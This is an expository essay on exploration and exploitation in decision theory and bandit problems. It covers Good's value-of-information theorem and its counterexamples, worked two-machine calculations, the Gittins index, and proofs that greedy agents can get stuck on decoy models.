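# Curiosity and exploitation in agents with a fixed utility function, and whether they need exploration bonuses

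## Exploration and exploitation for an agent with a fixed utility function

An agent that can learn about its options only by choosing them has to divide its choices between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best given its current beliefs, while exploration means choosing an option at least partly for what the agent will learn from it. For example, a commuter who takes the familiar road every morning never finds out how long the other routes take.

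Statisticians and computer scientists study this conflict as the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The agent faces several options, called arms, each with an unknown average payoff. It pulls one arm at a time and sees only that arm's payoff. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that this is the simplest setting because the number of arms is finite and they have no structure that would let the agent generalise from one to another.

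An agent with a fixed utility function need not value novelty for its own sake. People disagree about whether it will still explore enough or needs an exploration bonus, which is an amount added to an option's estimated value because little is known about that option. The disagreement rests on a few ideas from decision theory.

### Utility, expected utility and coherence

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an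 expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, changes no decision. An outcome with utility 0 is therefore not neutral in any absolute sense.

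A coherent agent is one whose choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results to total 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the axioms as follows. The agent can compare any two gambles. Its preferences never run in a circle. For any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

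The usual argument against circular preferences is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes. Suppose an agent holds A, will trade A for B and B for C, and will then pay a little to trade C for A. After three trades, each in line with its preferences, it has A again and less money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that an incoherent agent risks losing things it values, which puts some pressure on it to become coherent but does not prove that any particular agent is coherent.

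Coherence determines how an agent's beliefs and values combine, but not what the beliefs are. The *Decision Theory* entry calls the theory a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which beliefs and desires are reasonable. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, before any observation. Two agents with the same utility function and the same evidence can act quite differently because their priors differ, even if both update flawlessly. Much of the argument over exploration depends on the fact that coherence leaves the prior open.

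### Not knowing the world and not knowing the value

An agent can be uncertain about the world, like the walker with the umbrella, who does not know whether it will rain but knows exactly how bad a soaking would be. It can also be uncertain how much an outcome is worth by its own standard. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a mind that values cheesecake in proportion to its tastiness, where no calculation can determine in advance which recipe is tastiest. The utility function never changes, but the mind does not know what value it will assign to a cheesecake the mind has not eaten.

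A Bayesian agent can often handle both kinds of ignorance in the same way, by treating how tasty something would be as one more unknown fact and assigning probabilities to the possible answers. But this works only if the agent has probabilities to assign. It can base the probability of rain on records of past weather, but it is much less clear where the probabilities would come from for a kind of experience unlike any it has had.

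Curiosity can be instrumental or intrinsic. Instrumental curiosity is seeking information because it is expected to improve later choices, while intrinsic curiosity is valuing information or novelty for its own sake. Soares's *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes curiosity as something people care about as an end, as a drive that evolution installed, and as a set of behaviours useful for figuring out the world. Soares argues that a capable agent probably needs the behaviours but won't necessarily care about discovery as an end.

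In Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, an agent with only instrumental curiosity would search hard for better methods at first, search less as the improvements got smaller, and eventually just repeat the best method it had found. The cheesecake eater does this on a larger scale. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy's resources on new recipes, then turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found. A human would find this unbearable, but by the agent's own utility function nothing has gone wrong. So repetition alone is no evidence that an agent has explored too little. It has explored too little only if it could still have found something better, and finding it would have been worth the resources spent searching.

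### Two machines

A bandit problem with two slot machines makes these ideas exact. Each pull of either machine pays 1 or nothing, and a payoff of 1 has utility 1. The agent knows that the first machine pays with probability 0.6. At the start, it considers every payoff probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for the second machine. The agent knows the utility of a payoff, so it is uncertain only about the world.

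A greedy agent always takes the option with the highest estimated immediate payoff and ignores the value of learning. It estimates the unknown machine's payout rate as 0.5, the average of all rates from 0 to 1, so it pulls the known machine, whose rate is 0.6. Each pull teaches it nothing about the unknown machine, so it never tries that machine, even if it pays 99 times in 100. The agent believes there is a 40% chance that the unknown machine is better, but it doesn't use this when choosing.

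*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a version in which the agent's confidence comes from data. The agent has tried two actions a thousand times each and expects rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. It has tried a third only a handful of times and also expects 0.4, but with far less certainty. Avoiding the well-tested 0.4 action is sensible because it is almost certainly worse than the 0.6 action. The little-tested one might be the best, and an agent with a long future ought to find out. The greedy rule treats the two 0.4 actions alike because it uses only the average rewards.

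Suppose something does make the agent pull the unknown machine once. If it pays, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible rate θ by θ, because a machine with rate θ pays with probability θ. This shifts weight toward higher rates, and the flat prior becomes a density of 2θ, whose average is 2/3. If the machine does not pay, the density becomes 2(1 − θ), with average 1/3. In general, after s successes and f failures the average is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). After one success and one failure it is 1/2 again, but the belief is more concentrated around the middle than the flat prior was.

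Before the pull, the agent expects a success with probability 1/2, so the two possible later averages, 2/3 and 1/3, average out to its present estimate of 1/2. Any coherent agent can expect to learn something from a pull, but it cannot expect its estimate to rise on average. Any gain from what it learns must therefore come from acting differently afterwards. Here the agent should act differently after the two results, because 2/3 is above 0.6 and 1/3 is below it.

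Whether an agent has a reason to explore depends heavily on its prior. The agent with the spread-out prior can learn from trying the unknown machine. Another agent, certain that the machine pays exactly half the time, also has an estimate of 0.5 and also satisfies every axiom. But even a hundred successes would leave its estimate unchanged, so it has no reason to explore.

### Counting the future

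The value of a discovery also depends on how long the agent can use it. Researchers usually represent this with a discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each step of delay. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the total an agent tries to maximise as the sum of γ^t × R_t, where R_t is the payoff at step t. With γ = 0.9, a payoff ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of one received now, and pulling the known machine forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 60, and with γ = 0 only the present pull counts.

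In that last case the greedy rule is the right one. An agent that cares only about the next payoff is coherent and has no use for information. But an agent with γ = 0.99 that follows the greedy rule is making a mistake by its own standard, because it ignores effects on later payoffs it cares about. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids this mistake by maximising expected utility over its whole future, taking into account what it will learn along the way. We can calculate how much one trial of the unknown machine is worth to such an agent.

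Researchers often judge exploration by a different measure, regret, which is the total payoff lost by comparison with always taking the best option. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the formula

R_T = Tμ* − (μ_{j(1)} + μ_{j(2)} + … + μ_{j(T)}),

where T is the number of pulls, μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ_{j(t)} is that of the arm pulled at step t. If the unknown machine really pays 0.9, the greedy agent loses 0.3 at every pull, or 300 over a thousand. If the machine really pays 0.5, the greedy agent loses nothing. Averaged over the flat prior, the loss is 0.08 per pull. Some regret is the price of learning: for algorithms that do well across the whole range of bandit problems, it must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of pulls. That is much slower growth than a fixed loss on every pull.

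A choice that maximizes discounted utility can still lead to high regret, so proving that an agent has high regret does not prove that it chose badly by its own utility function. An agent that discounts steeply may be right to leave the unknown machine alone, even though it will then have large regret in the cases where that machine was better. The agent also cannot compute its own regret, because the formula uses the true averages, which it does not know.

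### The two claims

One side of the dispute holds that a coherent agent explores exactly as much as it should, because it can estimate the value of information and will explore whenever that value exceeds what it must give up. *If Anyone Builds It* considers the obvious objection that a person may dig at an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and find treasure, when it is hard to see how a calculation could have recommended digging. It replies that a mind could notice how often such investigations have turned up something useful, form the general idea of information that is useful for non-obvious reasons, and allow for it by checking odd patches of ground when doing so takes little effort. This is a good reply, but it relies on the agent having a prior that leaves room for useful surprises and being able to do the estimating, and coherence guarantees neither.

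Others argue that agents which maximise value get stuck unless exploring is rewarded separately. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* raises the possibility that coherent agents will reliably lose out to incoherent processes that pursue novelty, if the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley are right about the merits of searching for novelty instead of progress towards an objective. One reply in the same discussion is that seeking novelty is coherent, that learning is useful for almost any goal, and that the search methods in Lehman and Stanley's comparison could not plan ahead. Vendrov answers that when computing power is scarce, it is far from obvious that selection would favour anything like an explicit Bayesian planner. A commenter on Soares's essay similarly argues that a superintelligent mind could plan its way to curious behaviour, but a mind that is still learning may need a curiosity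 drive to reach that level.

These replies show that the two sides are partly talking about different agents. Defenders of coherence assume an agent that can look ahead and work out what a discovery would be worth, while their critics assume one that learns by trial and error, with limited computation and perhaps a poor prior. Amin and colleagues find both approaches in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from numerical rewards. Some methods use a prior over possible environments to approximate the optimal trade-off, and others add a bonus for uncertain actions. Any bonus above 0.1 on the unknown machine is enough to make the greedy agent in the two-machine example choose it.

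An agent that doesn't plan fully can still explore without a bonus, which complicates the claim that agents need one. The greedy agent could occasionally choose at random, though Russo and colleagues point out that this wastes trials on actions that are almost certainly bad. It could also use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, in which it draws one plausible rate for each machine from its current beliefs and pulls the machine with the highest draw. With the flat prior, it would try the unknown machine 40% of the time at the start, which is exactly the probability that this machine is the better one.

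A proof covers every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents nobody has built, so it can establish whether coherence guarantees enough exploration. It doesn't show whether any real agent has the required prior and computing power. A simulation can show that an algorithm fails and how often, but only for the algorithm and environment tested. For example, Russo and colleagues ran a greedy algorithm ten thousand times on three arms with mean rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and found that it did not always settle on the best arm.

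People have limited computation and deal with unfamiliar options every day, and an experimenter who sets the payoffs can compare their choices with the optimal ones. However, nobody can observe a person's utility function directly. Someone who tries an unfamiliar slot machine may want information that will help them win more later, or may simply enjoy finding out what it pays, and one choice is not enough to tell which. Experimenters can separate the two motives by varying whether the information could be useful later.

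## Proofs that a coherent agent pays for useful information

The claim that a coherent agent explores as much as it should rests on a theorem about free information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 in reply to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many more. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second probability if each is correct for its evidence. Good's answer was that a bettor who maximises expected utility can expect to choose better with more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of this answer back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

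### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts and can first see the result of an experiment without giving up any utility to do so. If the agent maximises expected utility, looking first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once. Looking is strictly better if the agent gives a nonzero probability to a result after which its present choice would no longer be the best.

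*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the value of information with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and the agent may bet on black, winning 3 or losing 1. Without more information, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent takes it. If the agent can first find out which urn the coin selected, it will bet only when that urn holds the black marbles, and it expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The information is worth 0.5 because it lets the agent avoid the losing bets.

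The general proof is short. Let P(H_i) be the probability of hypothesis i, u_ij the utility of act j if that hypothesis is true, and P(E_k | H_i) the probability that the experiment gives result k if that hypothesis is true. An agent that chooses at once picks the act with the highest expected utility, so it expects

max_j Σ_i P(H_i) u_ij.

The probabilities of the possible results add up to 1 under each hypothesis, so we can split this sum by result without changing its value:

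max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij.

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result. After result k, Bayes' rule gives hypothesis i the probability P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) / P(E_k). When the agent averages over the results, it multiplies by P(E_k), which cancels the denominator. It therefore expects

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij.

The last two lines differ only in the order of "max" and "sum over k". The terms being summed form a table with a row for each act and a column for each result. Choosing at once means adding up each row and taking the largest total. Looking first means taking the largest entry in each column and adding those up. The second number can't be smaller, because no entry in the best row is larger than the largest entry in its column.

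The theorem applies to the two slot machines, one known to pay 0.6 of the time and the other with a flat prior over its payout rate. Suppose the agent has one pull left and can first watch a free demonstration of the unknown machine. If the machine pays, the agent's estimate of its payout rate rises to 2/3 and the agent chooses it. Otherwise the agent chooses the known machine. Its expected payout is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.633, compared with 0.6 without the demonstration, so the demonstration is worth 0.033.

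If the known machine paid 0.7 instead, one demonstration would be worth nothing, because even a success would raise the estimate only to 2/3. Two demonstrations would still be worth watching, because there is a 1/3 chance that both succeed and raise the estimate to 3/4. The agent therefore expects 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.717 if it watches both. An agent that valued observations one at a time would see no reason to watch the first.

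The theorem is about expected utility, so true information can still lead to a worse outcome. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which staying indoors has utility 8, while going out has utility 14 if it is sunny, 6 if windy and 1 if rainy. The three kinds of weather are equally likely, so going out has an expected utility of 7 and the agent stays in. If the agent learns that it isn't raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10, so the agent goes out. On a windy day, it then gets 6 instead of 8. But the expected utility of asking whether it is raining is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 = 9.33, compared with 8 for staying in without asking, so the agent is right to ask.

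### What the theorem assumes

The experiment must not change the things the agent is choosing between. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked if he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. An ordinary pull on a slot machine meets this condition because it does not change the payout rate, but many real trials do not.

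The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that no agent should be certain of this, because how it will reason tomorrow is an empirical question, and something like a stroke could change the answer. In Neth's example, two horses are equally likely to win. A bet on either wins 1 or loses 2, so without information the agent doesn't bet. An accurate weather report would show which horse has a 3/4 chance of winning, and betting on that horse is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 0.25. But the agent might draw the wrong conclusion from the report and back the other horse, which is worth 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 2 = −1.25. If the chance of this mistake is above 1/6, the agent does better to ignore the report, or not to listen at all if it can't trust itself to ignore it. So a coherent agent can have a good reason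 to refuse free information, and this reason applies to any agent that learns imperfectly.

The report the agent receives must be true, and exactly one of the possible reports must be true in each situation. Pettigrew shows what can go wrong when two reports can both be true, using a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. The agent can take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it is not, so its expected value is −1/3. An informant will say "rose or teal" if the handkerchief is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. After either statement, an agent that only rules out the missing colour gives teal a probability of 1/2, values the gamble at 0.5 and accepts it. Before asking, it can foresee that it will always accept a gamble it now thinks is bad. This happens because the agent ignores how the informant chooses what to say. If it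 took this into account, it would know on hearing "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre.

Good's theorem assumes that choosing to look is not evidence about which act is best. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a reliable predictor who put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she did not. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will conclude that she predicted this and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 on average by its present probabilities. The agent should therefore not look, even though the weather outside is irrelevant. Skyrms adds that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, whether or not it causes them.

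London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further conditions on the prior and note that information can also do harm when other people react to the agent having it. They extend the theorem to agents that are unsure how much their options are worth to them, proving that considering an option in more detail before acting has positive expected utility under broad conditions. One condition is that the agent's present valuation of the option equals the average of the valuations it might reach, so the agent cannot expect the valuation to rise, as with the estimate for the unknown machine.

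### Agents that pay to avoid information

Good's proof assumes that the agent has a single set of probabilities and maximises expected utility. If either assumption fails, the agent may pay to avoid information.

Some philosophers hold that weak evidence justifies only a range of probabilities. Bradley and Steele change their urn example so that the agent knows only that each of the two urns holds ten marbles, and that ten of the twenty are black and ten are white. Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, black has a probability of exactly 1/2, and the bet is worth 1. Once it learns the urn, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because it doesn't know how the colours are divided between the urns. This widening is called dilation. If the agent follows a cautious rule called Γ-maximin, it picks the act with the best worst-case expected utility. The worst case for the bet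 is now a loss of 1, so the agent declines and gets 0. It can foresee this before learning the urn, so it will pay anything up to 1 not to be told.

The loss can be large. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes an agent that knows the probability p of an event, then makes an observation that leaves it with no idea of the probability. Following its cautious rule, it then guesses at random. If p is 0.99, the agent would guess right 99% of the time by ignoring the observation, but it guesses right only half the time after using it. An agent that uses a single probability distribution and Bayes' rule cannot have this kind of conflict between its earlier and later choices.

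Whether free information can hurt an agent depends largely on whether the agent can commit to a plan in advance. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines the value of a signal by letting the agent choose, before the signal arrives, what to do after each possible message. Some plans do the same thing whatever the message is, so having the signal can't make the best plan worse. An agent that could commit to betting whichever urn came up would lose nothing by being told which one it was. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive decision rule, under which an agent with a range of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to.

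The other exception concerns attitudes to risk. An agent can be cautious with money and still maximise expected utility, if each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Good's theorem covers that agent. It does not cover agents with the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Pettigrew presents them as two choices about a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
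|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| C | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| D | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because neither is. Suppose they can first find out whether their ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it isn't, each choice is between £1m for sure and ten chances in eleven of £5m. Someone who would then take the sure million will end up with C, although they now prefer D. Someone who would take the gamble will end up with B, although they now prefer A. Either way, they would pay not to find out before one of the two choices. So would an agent with these preferences who follows a theory that allows them, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility.

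Some philosophers treat these results as an argument for ordinary expected utility, since paying to avoid free evidence looks irrational. Neth objects that this standard is too strict, because even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser will sometimes avoid free evidence if it doubts its own updating. Unlike the urn and lottery cases, Neth's case applies to a coherent agent.

### Paying for a trial

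In a bandit problem, gathering information usually means giving up some expected payoff, because each pull uses up a turn. Pettigrew points out that the theorem's framework can easily account for this by subtracting what the agent gives up to get the evidence from what it expects to gain from it. At the start, the agent gives up 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in expected payoff on a pull of the unknown machine. Whether the information is worth that loss depends on how many pulls are left.

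Suppose the agent has three pulls and does not discount future rewards. Staying with the known machine is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the agent tries the unknown machine first, it expects 0.5 from that pull and has two left.

If the trial paid, the estimate is 2/3. Pulling the unknown machine again yields 2/3 on average. If that pull also pays, which has probability 2/3, the estimate rises to 3/4 and the agent uses the unknown machine for its last pull. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/2 and the agent goes back to 0.6. The two pulls are together worth

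2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367,

which is better than 1.2 from the known machine.

If the trial did not pay, the estimate is 1/3. A success on the next pull would only raise it to 1/2, so the agent would use the known machine for the last pull either way. Pulling the unknown machine again is therefore worth 1/3 + 0.6 = 0.933, while using the known machine for both pulls is worth 1.2, so the agent uses the known machine.

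The trial succeeds half the time, so trying the unknown machine first is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 1.367 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783.

This is less than 1.8, so the agent should stay with the known machine. It also shouldn't plan to try the other machine later, because fewer pulls would be left in which to use the result.

With four pulls left, staying is worth 2.4. To value a trial, start with the situations in which the agent would have two pulls left:

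- After two successes the estimate is 3/4. Another success would raise it to 4/5, and a failure would lower it to 3/5, level with the known machine. Pulling the unknown machine is worth 3/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 1.5, which is better than 1.2.
- After one success and one failure the estimate is 1/2. Another success would only bring it up to 3/5, so pulling the unknown machine is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The agent takes 1.2 from the known machine.
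- After two failures the estimate is 1/4, and the agent again takes 1.2.

Now go back one pull, to when the agent has seen the result of its trial and has three pulls left. After a success, using the unknown machine again is worth

2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067,

which is better than 1.8. After a failure it is worth 1/3 + 1/3 × 1.2 + 2/3 × 1.2 = 1.533, so the agent returns to the known machine for 1.8. Trying the unknown machine first is therefore worth

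0.5 + 0.5 × 2.067 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.433.

This is more than 2.4, so the agent should explore. Only the number of remaining pulls has changed, not its utility function or its beliefs about the machine. The table gives the same calculation for one to five pulls. The last column is what the agent expects to gain later from the trial, compared with using the known machine throughout. The trial is worthwhile when this gain exceeds the 0.1 the agent expects to lose on the trial itself.

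| Pulls left | Known machine throughout | Unknown machine first | Later gain from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.087 | 0.187 |

With four pulls, trying the unknown machine beats staying only because the agent can learn more than once. If it had to settle on one machine straight after the trial, the three pulls after a success would be worth 3 × 2/3 = 2, and the whole plan would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.4, the same as staying. The extra 0.033 comes from the chance to abandon the unknown machine if it does badly later.

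### Planning over beliefs

These calculations treat the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. In the two-machine problem, its state consists of the number of pulls left, n, and the numbers of successes s and failures f it has seen on the unknown machine. A pull on that machine changes the state in a predictable way. With m = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) as the current estimate, the agent moves to s + 1 successes with probability m and to f + 1 failures with probability 1 − m. The value of each state is then

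V_n(s, f) = max{ 0.6 + V_{n−1}(s, f), m + m V_{n−1}(s + 1, f) + (1 − m) V_{n−1}(s, f + 1) }.

This is a Bellman equation. It defines the value of a state as the largest available sum of the next payoff and the value of the state that follows. The first option is the known machine, which leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, and the second is the unknown machine, which changes them. With four pulls left, the states that might follow a trial are worth 0.5 × 2.067 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.933 on average, compared with 1.8 if the beliefs stay the same. The difference, 0.133, is the value of learning from the trial. By Good's theorem this difference is never negative, because it compares continuing with and without seeing the result, when seeing it doesn't reduce the payoff.

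The same method works in much more complicated settings. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, points out that an instruction to maximise expected utility in an unknown environment is incomplete, because the expectation depends on the environment. A prior over environments completes the instruction. The Bayes-optimal policy for that prior determines how much to explore and how much to exploit, but is usually very hard to compute.

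Engineers reached the same idea by studying how to control machinery. In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described a controller for a system whose behaviour is not fully known. The controller's signals have to both direct the system and reveal how it responds, which Feldbaum called dual control. The controller minimises a single expected loss, so it probes the system when probing reduces that loss.

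### The Gittins index

With several unknown machines, the agent's state has to include its beliefs about all of them, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found that, under certain conditions, the agent can evaluate each machine separately.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) defines an arm's index by supposing that the agent's only other option is a machine that pays a fixed amount on every pull. The agent can switch to the machine for good at any time. It tries the uncertain arm first if the fixed amount is low and switches at once if the amount is high. The Gittins index is the amount at which the agent is indifferent between these two choices. Scully and Terenin prove that, when an agent discounts the future and the arms are independent, a policy is optimal if and only if it always pulls an arm with the highest index.

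They use a problem about boxes to show how this differs from looking one step ahead. The agent already has 10 and can open two boxes for a fee of 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. At the end, the agent keeps only the best prize it has, which may be the original 10. Opening the first box and then stopping improves its position by 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1 on average, while opening the second and then stopping improves it by 1/5 × 8 − 1 = 0.6. So an agent that looks one step ahead opens the first box.

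The index of a box is the size of the prize in hand at which opening the box is just worth the fee. For the first box, 1/2 × (14 − g) = 1 gives an index g of 12. For the second, 1/5 × (18 − g) = 1 gives 13. The agent should therefore open the second box first, and open the first box only if the second is empty. This order is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order. The riskier box should come first because the agent loses little by finding it empty when it can still open the other.

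In 1992, Richard Weber gave a short explanation of why one number per arm is enough. In his argument, the agent pays a fee for every pull, and each arm's fee starts at its index, which makes playing the arm a fair game. If an arm does so badly that the agent would rather stop, its fee drops until the game is fair again. The fee never rises. No policy can expect to win more than it pays in fees. An agent that always pulls the arm with the highest index breaks even, because it never leaves an arm that has become worth more than its fee. It also pays the highest fees first. Earlier payments count for more under discounting, and waiting doesn't change an arm's fees, so no other order of play gives higher total fees. So no other policy can have a higher expected payoff.

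This argument works only if the arms are independent. If pulling one machine also taught the agent about another, the second machine's fees would depend on the agent's pulls on the first. Scully and Terenin describe the optimality result as fragile for reasons like this, though they find that choosing by the index often works well even where it isn't optimal. The commuter's roads are probably not independent, since a traffic jam on one sends drivers to the others.

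Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, split the index into the expected payoff of the next pull and the remainder, which they call the learning component. They proved that if two arms have the same expected payoff, the one with the more uncertain payout rate has the larger learning component. Their proof covers arms that either pay or don't, like the slot machines, and arms with normally distributed payoffs.

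With a discount factor of 0.9, the untried machine has an expected payoff of 0.5 and an index of about 0.70, so its learning component is 0.20. After one success and one failure, the expected payoff is again 0.5, but the index falls to about 0.63 and the learning component to 0.13. With a discount factor of 0.99, the untried machine's index is about 0.87. In each case the agent should prefer the unknown machine to the known one. The learning component acts as an exploration bonus, but it doesn't have to be added separately because it follows from the agent's prior, its discount factor and the payoffs it already cares about.

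### One objective, relative to a prior

Exploration and exploitation do conflict in the choice of a single action. With four pulls left, the agent accepts an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.6 to learn what the machine does. But it is still maximising one quantity, its total expected payoff, rather than balancing payoff against a separate desire for knowledge. The value of learning is included in that total, as payoff the agent expects from later pulls.

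How much the agent explores still depends on its prior. If it is certain that the unknown machine pays half the time, the learning component is zero, but a much less dogmatic prior can also prevent exploration. Suppose the prior density is 2(1 − θ), which is what an agent with a flat prior would believe after one failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, the unknown machine's index is then about 0.50, and the agent stays with the known machine for ever. The agent with the flat prior has the same utility function and discount factor but tries the unknown machine immediately, and both agents are Bayes-optimal.

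A reasonable prior does not guarantee a good outcome either. An agent with the flat prior and four pulls left will stop playing the unknown machine if the first pull fails, which happens one time in ten even when that machine succeeds with probability 0.9.

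## Proofs that an agent can settle on the wrong action for good

An agent that gives up on the better of two machines after an unlucky pull may never find out that it was wrong. It keeps pulling the other machine, which pays about what the agent expects, so it has no reason to reconsider. This is a local equilibrium, in which the results of the agent's own actions confirm its beliefs even though an action it no longer tries is better. Similarly, a commuter who wrongly thinks the bridge is always jammed, and so always takes the tunnel, doesn't find out that the bridge is sometimes clear.

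Greedy agents get stuck in local equilibria most easily, and the proofs about them are the most complete. But agents that look ahead and take the value of learning into account can get stuck too.

### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when a greedy agent can get stuck on the wrong arm. The agent has a finite list of models, each giving an average payoff for every arm. One model is true, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent starts with the results of at least one pull. In each round it finds the model with the smallest total squared error on all the payoffs so far, then pulls the arm with the highest average payoff under that model.

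A decoy is a false model whose best arm pays exactly what the model predicts, on average, but less than the arm that is really best. If f* is the true model, with best arm a*, then a false model f_d with best arm a_d is a decoy when

f_d(a_d) = f*(a_d) < f*(a*).

Suppose the known slot machine pays out 60% of the time and the unknown one 90%. A model in which the unknown machine pays out only 50% of the time is then a decoy. An agent that believes this model will pull the known machine and win 60% of the time. Its results match the model's prediction because the model is wrong only about the machine the agent isn't pulling.

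Whether there is a decoy depends on what the agent knows about how the arms are related. If it knew that the two rates add up to 1.5, it could infer from the first machine's rate of 0.6 that the second pays 0.9, and the false model would not be on its list. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the true average payoff of any suboptimal arm is enough to show that the arm is suboptimal. This holds exactly when the true model has no decoy. If a suboptimal arm could still be the best given its true payoff, some model on the list gives it that payoff and makes it the best arm, and that model is a decoy.

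### What happens with and without a decoy

Let K be the number of arms and T_0 the number of pulls the agent starts with. Let Γ be the smallest difference, ignoring zeros, between what the true model and any other model on the list predict for the same arm. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if there is no decoy, the greedy agent's expected regret after t rounds is at most

T_0 + (K/Γ)² × O(log t),

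where O(log t) means at most some constant times the logarithm of t. If there is a decoy, and the agent starts with one pull of each arm, there is a positive probability p that it pulls the decoy's best arm in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

(t − T_0) × p × (f*(a*) − f*(a_d)),

which grows in proportion to time.

To prove the first part, suppose the agent has pulled a suboptimal arm many times. The arm's average payoff is very probably within Γ/2 of its true value, so any model that is wrong about this arm fits the data worse than the true model does. The agent therefore chooses a model that is right about the arm. Since the problem is self-identifiable, the arm is suboptimal in every such model, and the agent stops pulling it.

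The second part relies on two unlucky events. First, the agent's initial pulls of the other arms give payoffs close to those the decoy predicts. Second, the average payoff of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true value forever. The events concern different arms, so they are independent, and each has a positive probability. If both happen, the decoy fits the data best in every round, so the agent keeps pulling the decoy's best arm, and the new payoffs also fit the decoy.

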